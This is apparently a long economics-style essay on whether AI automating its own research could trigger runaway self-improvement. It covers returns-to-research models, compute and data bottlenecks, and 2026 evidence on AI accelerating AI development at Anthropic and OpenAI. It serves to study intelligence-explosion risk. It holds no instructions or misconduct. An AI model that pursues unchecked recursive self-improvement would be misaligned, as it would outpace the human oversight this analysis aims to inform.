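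To project future growth, they simulate a model in which machines gradually take over tasks in both research and production. New ideas make machines better, which leads to more automation and more ideas. In one version, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector since 1950, and growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the other, the entire economy automates as the computer sector has, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Both versions are based on the same decades of steady growth, but they treat different parts of the economy as typical, much as β differs between chips and corn.

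Even the explosive version is slow compared with what some people expect. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it assumes automation will come earlier than in any scenario Jones considers.

Jones does not think the long record of 2% growth rules out an acceleration. In his 2026 essay, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to delay it. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices almost instantly, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Large gains arrive only once machines do the vast majority of such tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*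 (2026) takes this as a strong reason to expect modest effects in the medium term, even if AI improves very quickly.

The essay also warns that weak links may bring the dangers of AI forward even as they hold back its benefits. A chain breaks when any one link breaks, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it did much for economic growth.

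### Researchers from outside the loop

The number of researchers rose because the population grew, more people went to college, and companies and governments hired a larger share of the graduates. Better technology helped pay for this, but after the demographic transition it no longer made the population grow. So L in the research equation was determined from outside, and the loop was not closed in the sense that premise 1 requires.

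This makes the evidence very strong against one hypothesis and almost useless against another. Suppose first that existing knowledge alone is enough for exponential or faster growth, so that β is 0 or less. A 23-fold rise in research effort should then have turned 2% growth into at least 46%. Steady growth would have been next to impossible, so the likelihood ratio is close to zero and the sceptic is right to count the steady record against this hypothesis.

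Suppose instead that β is positive, but that growth would accelerate if technology could also produce researchers. This hypothesis predicts steady growth at λn/β for as long as people supplied the research. The hypothesis that growth would never accelerate predicts the same, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1.

Steady growth alone reveals little about the returns to research, as chips and corn show. Chip density grew at a steady 35% a year for 43 years, and crop yields grew at about 1.5% a year for even longer. Yet the estimated returns to research differ by a factor of 36 between chips and corn seeds. Bloom and colleagues could find this difference only by comparing the growth with the research effort behind it, as Fermi compared his neutron counts with the size of the pile.

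As technology advances, the remaining problems get harder, but researchers also get better instruments and computers. β is measured from spending data, so it reflects only the net effect. If machines took over research tasks faster than they did in the past, β in the same field could fall without the problems themselves getting any easier.

The crop data end in 2009, the chip data in 2014, the economy-wide data in 2015 and the automation data in 2023. Throughout these periods, people still did the research tasks that machines could not, and their number grew by at most a few per cent a year.

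## What changes when AI does the research

An AI researcher is a program running on computers. A company that wants twice as many can buy twice as many computers, or rewrite the program so that each copy needs half the computing power. If C is the amount of computing power and A is the efficiency of the software, the supply of research labour is

L = CA.

Substituting this into the research equation, dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β), gives

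dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Handing the research to AI therefore raises the growth exponent from 1 − β, with a fixed number of people, to 1 + λ − β, with a fixed stock of computers. The exponent is above 1 if λ is larger than β, which means the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. A 1% improvement in the software slows further percentage growth by about β%, because ideas get harder to find. It also adds 1% to the number of researchers, which speeds growth up by about λ%.

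This closes a loop that was open while people did the research, so premise 1 of the argument from past stability fails for AI.

### One set of numbers, two outcomes

Suppose λ is 0.6, β is 0.5, and the number of human researchers grows by 2% a year. On the balanced growth path, technology grows by 0.6 × 2%/0.5 = 2.4% a year as long as the hiring continues. If AI takes over the research, the same λ and β give a growth exponent of 1 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1, which means runaway growth. The table starts each case at 2.4% and changes only who does the research.

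| Who does the research | Growth exponent | Growth of technology |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of people | 0.5 | Falls to 1.2% after 83 years |
| People, 2% more each year | 0.5 | Stays at 2.4% |
| AI on a fixed stock of computers | 1.1 | Reaches 4.8% after 208 years and infinity after 417 |

Ideas are exactly as hard to find in the bottom row as in the middle row. Someone who lived through two centuries of the middle row would have seen perfectly steady growth and could have cited it as evidence against any runaway.

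The runaway in the bottom row is very slow because AI replaces the human researchers one for one. A company would probably run many more AI researchers than that. A hundredfold increase in research labour would multiply growth by 100^0.6, or about 16, raising it to 38% a year and shortening the 417 years to 26. Leading developers now employ thousands of researchers, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that one such developer's present computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs.

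An increase on that scale would be far outside the tested range, which is a problem for both AI optimists and sceptics. The calculation assumes that λ stays at 0.6 however many researchers there are. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful pieces, work on them at the same time and combine the results. If crowding lowered λ from 0.6 to 0.4, r would fall to 0.8 and the growth exponent to 0.9, and the runaway would end. The essay still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion, though probably a later one.

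### The same substitution with harder ideas

Automating research doesn't always cause a runaway. For the whole American economy, β is about 3.1 with λ set to 1 in the final version of Bloom and colleagues' paper, down from 3.4 in the working paper. The growth exponent after automation would then be 1 + 1 − 3.1 = −1.1. Growth that began at 2% would halve in about 24 years with a fixed stock of computers, compared with about 16 years with a fixed number of human researchers. The feedback would therefore slow the decline but not prevent it.

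If computing power grows at a steady rate c, research labour grows at c plus the growth of technology, g. A balanced growth path then requires λ(c + g) = βg, so

g = rc/(1 − r),

provided that r is below 1. Without the feedback, growth would be rc. The loop therefore multiplies growth by 1/(1 − r), the same factor as for any loop with a constant gain below 1. For the whole economy, r is about 0.32 and the factor is about 1.5. If computing power grew as fast as human research effort had to grow to sustain 2%, automated research would raise growth to about 3% and hold it there.

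A sceptic who believes that AI software resembles the economy as a whole can therefore accept full automation and still expect no runaway self-improvement. But that argument depends on a measured value of r, which we cannot infer from the absence of past explosions.

### What a steady past can measure

If r is 0.3, steady growth of 2.4% requires research effort to grow by 8% a year. If r is 1.2, 2% is enough. On a balanced growth path,

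r = (growth rate of technology)/(growth rate of research effort).

Steady past growth is especially useful here because the formula is exact only when technology grows at a constant rate. It can therefore help predict a runaway, even though it can't rule one out.

This division is the simplest method surveyed in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a group that tracks progress in AI. The paper applies it to the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random shocks gives about 0.25.

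Steady growth also makes it hard to separate the benefit of more researchers (λ) from the effect of ideas getting harder to find (β), because technology and research effort rise together. In the American data, technology and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, so 67 annual observations contain about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent ones would. The best estimates are 1.33 for λ and 5.42 for β, with standard errors of 0.82 and 2.51, but the ratio of λ to β is known much more precisely.

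Whether a runaway occurs depends only on that ratio, but its speed depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.05, r would still be 1.2, but the 417 years in the table would become more than 4,000.

Erdil and colleagues also point out that the American record proves little by itself. When they refitted their model to 100 random resamplings of the data, six gave a negative λ, which would mean that hiring more researchers slowed progress. They conclude that anyone who thinks more research drove American growth needs independent reasons for that belief. A precise estimate of r depends on the same belief, though few people would find it hard to defend.

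### Estimates for software

Software is closer to the AI loop than corn or the whole economy is. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, between 2013 and 2024. They converted each gain in playing strength into the reduction in computing power needed to play equally well, then compared these efficiency gains with research effort. They estimated an r of 0.83, just below the threshold.

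Other researchers have made similar comparisons for AI itself. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) collects their results and adds a new estimate based mainly on the falling cost of running AI models.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
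| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

An often-cited 2025 analysis by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided the speed of software improvement in several fields by the growth of research inputs and got a range of 1 to 4. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the language-model range and Eth and Davidson's range have no values below 1.

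Much of the spread comes from the choice of measure. Cunningham and colleagues take both algorithmic efficiency and research effort to have tripled every year, which puts r at exactly 1. But they also list estimates that efficiency rises only 1.5-fold a year for small models, or as much as tenfold when every part of making a model is counted. If research effort still triples, these estimates would put r at 0.4 and 2.1 respectively, comparing growth rates on a logarithmic scale.

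Research effort is just as hard to define. For chess, it could mean the few people who work on the leading engines or everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group grows faster, so choosing it gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues also warn that some of the progress may come from more computing power for experiments. If computing power grew faster than the number of researchers, a calculation that counts only people overestimates r.

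So r for the whole economy is well below 1, while r for AI software could be above or below 1. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

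### Several weak loops together

Better AI can also design better chips, which then run more AI, and it earns money that buys computers and pays for research. The analysis above leaves out these effects because it treats software as a self-contained technology. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output finances more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these feedback loops overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough.

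As with Burtsev's two laboratories, two sectors can cross the threshold together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software increases the yearly flow of new software improvements by 0.7% and of new hardware improvements by 0.6%, while a 1% improvement in hardware increases both flows by 0.4%. Neither sector can speed up alone, because 0.7 and 0.4 fall short of 1 by 0.3 and 0.6.

By Cunningham and colleagues' test, such a pair can sustain an acceleration if the product of its two cross-links is larger than the product of its two shortfalls. Here the cross-links give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the shortfalls give 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the pair meets the condition. If software is improving by 10% a year and hardware by 8.5%, for instance, both rates will rise. With more than two sectors, the links are put in a matrix, and the condition is that its largest eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the network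 as a whole, is above 1.

The economic loops work in a similar way. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strengths of three channels have to add up to more than 1: the software loop, the training computers and data that AI's earnings buy, and extra computing power for research. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7, the other two would only need to add more than 0.3.

Newman and Chollet judged their examples of feedback loops one at a time, so the fact that none exploded is little evidence of what they might do together. Chips, software and the economy were only weakly connected in the past because people did most of the research. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, based on recent trends in AI, growth reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the research elsewhere. They call the simulation simple. Building factories and power stations also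 takes time, so a runaway that needs hardware would probably be slower than one in software alone.

### More researchers or better ones

The equation L = CA has the odd implication that enough copies of a weak researcher are as good as a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If only total labour mattered, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford.

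To avoid this, Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. The scarcest tasks limit total output, as in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy.

If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people increasingly limit the pace of research. With 90% of tasks automated, unlimited AI labour could raise research output at most tenfold if research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, or at most about 370-fold if tasks can substitute for one another as easily as Tadepalli assumes.

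If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour spreads over more tasks. Total research output then can't exceed what people and AI systems could supply together, so growth eventually slows as ideas get harder to find. A runaway therefore requires both kinds of returns to be above 1. It can happen without full automation if the share of tasks left to people shrinks quickly enough.

To estimate the returns for efficiency, Tadepalli pools several estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. It fell about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grew about 2.4-fold, which gives the r of 1.07 in the table. The estimate for capability starts from the "time horizon" of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It has doubled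 about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. On the assumed mix of short and long tasks, each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. The estimated returns for capability are 3.45.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency was the lower return in 80%. As Tadepalli warns, the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the chosen ranges and on a model that leaves out computing power for experiments. The capability figure also assumes that AI research has the same mix of task lengths as the 96 tasks METR uses. The finding about efficiency is more useful because researchers can use it to decide what to measure. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves accounts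 for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a runaway occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs combined.

Even runaway progress in AI research might not make AI better at everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are valuable in the wider economy. Improvement could accelerate where a computer can check the results, as in programming and mathematics, and remain slow where useful data is scarce.

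### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which need computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Researchers who thought faster would still have to wait for their experiments to run. Yudkowsky raised this problem with Chollet when he guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times faster.

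Suppose that total research effort R depends on labour L and experimental computing power E through

R = L^s E^(1−s),

where s is the weight of labour. If better software supplies more labour but E is fixed, the growth exponent becomes 1 + sλ − β, and a runaway requires sr to be above 1. If a company divides its budget efficiently, s equals labour's share of spending. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models, by another estimate in Cunningham and colleagues' survey. With s at one third, r would have to be above 3, higher than any central estimate in the table. A thousandfold increase in labour would raise research effort only tenfold. Yudkowsky's 50-fold would need an s of about 0.57.

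That formula still lets researchers compensate for a shortage of computers. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, extra researchers don't help once the computers are fully occupied. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily one can replace the other, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power. Their estimates ranged from fixed proportions to easy substitution, so this bottleneck could be decisive or fairly minor.

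One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If they reduce it by the same factor as they increase the supply of labour, E grows along with A and the threshold returns to r = 1. This works only if experiments can stay small while the best models grow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that, on the limited data available, software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. But it notes that researchers can already extrapolate from very small experiments, and that more research might improve the method. AI systems are also sometimes better than people at predicting which research ideas will work, and good predictions would reduce the number of experiments needed.

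Training time, as well as the number of computers, could slow progress. A large training run can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between generations of models unless developers keep improving the same model after its main training.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments would be a poor guide if the best ideas worked only in large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, innovations whose benefit depends on scale supplied a factor of 2,700. The others supplied the remaining factor of about 2.6, or about 9% a year. If that were the only progress possible on a fixed stock of computers, and research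 staff had still grown 2.4-fold a year, r would be about 0.1.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an extreme case. Let T be the computing power used for training, and suppose that

capability = min(A, T) × T.

When T = 100, increasing A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Increasing A further, even to a million, adds no capability until someone buys more computers, so runaway improvement in algorithms past that point would not make AI more capable.

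They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because that is what they were looking for. Companies kept buying more computers, so they had little reason to develop methods for small training runs, and no way to test methods that needed far larger runs. With a fixed supply of computers, researchers might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

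This is plausible, but largely untested. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so the leading companies have never had to improve AI on a fixed stock of computers. Premise 4 therefore fails here whether the record is used to argue against a runaway or for one. The record can't show that a runaway in software alone is impossible, and an r of 1.9 measured while computing power was growing this fast is a risky guide to what would happen without that growth.

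### Progress that came from data

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may be better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of algorithms and data in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text. They trained small models with different combinations of recipes and texts, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

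Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced it by a factor of about 44. In 2019 the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers had far larger collections from across the web, and they trained programs to select the most useful pages.

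The supply of internet text could be a serious bottleneck. Nobody can repeat the internet's growth to produce more text, and filtering a fixed collection has limited benefits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a projection that the supply will be too small to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028.

But the result may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity and has to use it on good text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger collection of lower average quality. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, and a test on small models can't measure that benefit.

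AI systems can also produce some of their own training data. In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the answers. This is harder in biology, where feedback may require slow and expensive laboratory work. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has also pointed out that many past improvements in data look like work automated researchers could do, by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results.

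The effect on r depends on whether AI can repeat the gains from data. On a logarithmic scale, better recipes supplied about a third of the 44-fold improvement. If the same split between recipes and data held for large models and AI could repeat none of the gains from data, the language-model estimate of 1.89 would fall to about 0.65. If automated researchers could keep improving the data as quickly as people did, the estimate would stay at 1.89.

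## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The returns to research in AI software may be above or below 1, so it helps to check whether AI progress has already changed speed. Researchers often measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that a model's score rises by about 15 points when its training compute increases tenfold, and by about 4.5 points when it doubles.

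Multiplying computing power by a given factor is therefore always worth the same number of points, so a straight line on the index represents exponential progress, and a steeper one represents faster exponential progress. If the growth exponent were above 1, the line would keep getting steeper even if companies stopped adding staff and computers.

The best scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's own models began to improve faster in late 2025. Sceptics can therefore no longer cite a single straight-line trend, and the dispute is now about what caused these changes.

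### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

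Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, and it adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark scores but have to rely on METR's account of the rest.

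METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of METR's evidence uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

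That interval reflects only random variation in the scores under one method of analysis. When METR varied the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

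METR also guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80%, though it thinks other causes helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that the simplest alternative, faster growth in training computing power, does not explain the acceleration. The 80% estimate is the number that matters most for the feedback loop, but it is also the hardest to check because METR's reasons for it are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

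Anthropic's public statements were more cautious. In August it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, where the central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The two statements are compatible, but a reader of the public one would probably have assumed a speed-up well below 2.

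METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The size of the change surprised people who had thought hard about it. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, how likely it was that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The typical expert said 20% and the typical superforecaster said 8%. Anthropic may have achieved a good part of that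 increase within little more than a year.

### One big jump or a steeper line

Much of the apparent acceleration depends on a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that AECI scores rose from about 153 to about 161 in the two months leading up to Mythos Preview. A gain of that size took about six months at the earlier pace.

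The estimated acceleration depends heavily on when the analyst assumes the trend changed. If it changed with Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, growth rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed with Opus 4.6, in February 2026, growth rose 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The higher figure mostly reflects the jump itself, and two months of data are too little to expect growth of 67 points a year to continue.

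The jump could have ordinary explanations. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that it might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on the index. The company might also have used an unusually large amount of computing power on one model. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessors, which suggested that it was about five times as large. If Anthropic also trained it with five times the computing power, that would add about 10 points by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, which is more than the whole jump.

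Later models make it harder to attribute the whole change of pace to Mythos. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no other change. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and are evidence that the jump was not the only change.

The scores don't rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Two of the unreleased models have the same dates as released ones, and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, so they may be other versions of the same models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

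### A gain that reached Anthropic late

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The top ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. This coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.

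Most of the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then held the top scores for a while. The scores of Anthropic's models also began to rise about twice as fast, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar factor. If coding agents had produced a further doubling on top of the gain from reinforcement learning, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did before 2024, but they aren't. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year late.

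Nobody credited the 2024 acceleration to AI agents, because agents then were not good enough to help much. The index can therefore rise twice as fast without any feedback from AI to AI research, so acceleration alone can't prove that this feedback is strong. The late arrival of reinforcement learning would also explain why the speed-up falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already made the same gain.

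METR can accept part of this argument. It says that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, and the 80% figure refers to why progress is still fast, not why it first sped up. METR also had access to Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist did not. But this reply depends on data that isn't public. On the public evidence alone, a single cause, the late gain from reinforcement learning, explains the timing and size of both bends.

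If Anthropic was only catching up, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate, and companies that had already caught up should not speed up again. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, scores at both companies should start rising faster again.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record that seems to show such a second bend. It concerns pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. For each small piece of text, called a token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of

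−log(probability given to the token that actually came next).

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, explains that predicting data well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. He believes that progress in training compressors is the key to understanding progress in AI.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. A line with one bend, fitted to the figures, shows loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. With natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before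 the bend and 17% a year after.

This change is especially striking because, under the usual scaling laws, each doubling of computing power lowers loss by less than the one before. With steady spending, progress should therefore have slowed gradually.

But part of the sevenfold change comes from slow progress beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, although they are almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved while the company made its models better by other means, and any recovery looks large compared with a rate close to zero. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios between about four and ten.

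The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the average loss per token even if a model's understanding stays the same. OpenAI also concedes that its test sample is small. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is. The token change happened in 2024, so it would not by itself explain a bend in 2026.

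The blogger gw thinks the bend has a more ordinary cause (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). For about two years, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply these delayed ideas together with computing power it had accumulated but could not previously use well. gw dates the later GPT-6.2 to five or six months after Spud, long enough for another large training run.

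gw's explanation accounts well for the date and size of the bend without assuming any help from AI. AI may still have contributed, because agents could have helped OpenAI solve its pretraining problems. A company can apply two years of delayed research only once, so the explanation will become less convincing if the loss keeps falling at the new pace through several more models.

Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. One reason may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies test on different data, so their loss levels are not comparable.

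If much of OpenAI's acceleration was a recovery from a stall, we would expect Anthropic's to be milder, and it is. But Anthropic had no such stall and still accelerated somewhat, which OpenAI's backlog can't explain.

### Why the loss and the indices disagree

If OpenAI's models improved at an accelerating pace in 2026, the capability indices should have started rising faster at about the same time. Neither the ECI nor METR's own index did. In a 5 December note described by Techkoll, three METR researchers offer a possible reason. Two models can predict the next token equally well, while one of them is far better at using thousands of tokens to plan, check its work and correct mistakes. Models with this skill score higher on the indices, but a base model's loss doesn't measure it.

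Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that gaining those 22 points would have taken about 30 times as much computing power for training. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss.

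An index can therefore rise in a straight line while the causes of its rise change. Reinforcement learning may have supplied most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, and pretraining more of it in 2026. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less carefully than its reports. The hypothesis is plausible, and it weakens the loss record as evidence of a feedback loop, because one part of AI development can speed up while another slows down.

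### The 15 per cent threshold

A faster pace shows that something has changed, but a runaway depends on how much each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate this in September 2026. They multiply three quantities, and progress can accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if

r × e × 6.5 > 1.

Here r is the returns to research, e is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional ECI point, and 6.5 is the number of ECI points AI gains when algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.7-fold (one unit on a natural log scale).

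They take r to be 1, so the condition becomes e > 1/6.5, or about 15%. Improving AI by one point through better algorithms takes about 15% more efficiency. When r is 1, that efficiency gain makes further ideas harder to find by just enough to cancel a 15% increase in research effort. So the pace will rise only if the better AI makes research more than 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

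For the actual value of e, Cunningham and colleagues had to improvise. They compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent and scores 16 points less. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. At the end, Anthropic's engineers said it made them about four times as productive. An increase of about 9% per point, repeated 16 times, gives a factor of four:

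1.09^16 ≈ 4.

Since 9% is below 15%, they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they stress how uncertain this is. The corresponding gain is about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required an almost twelvefold uplift.

The inputs are uncertain enough that modest changes to them can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs at a time.

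| Assumptions | Extra research effort per point | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, r = 1 | 9% | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift, r = 1 | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift for staff, who supply a third of research effort, r = 1 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold uplift, r = 1.89 | 9% | 1.06 |
| Fourfold uplift for staff, who supply a third of research effort, r = 1.89 | 3% | 0.35 |

The third row accounts for the computing power that experiments need. With its gain of 0.19, the loop would have to become about five times stronger to reach the threshold, which is the lower end of Naam's estimate. The fourth row uses the highest central estimate of r for language models and puts the loop just above the threshold. Reaching the threshold takes both a high r and enough computing power for experiments, whereas there are several ordinary reasons to think the gain is lower.

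The value of r may be out of date. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort was growing much faster than the threefold a year Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and algorithms were still improving at the old pace, r would be below 1. But both growth rates may have changed since the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, and the formula for r is exact only when progress is steady.

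### How much faster researchers work

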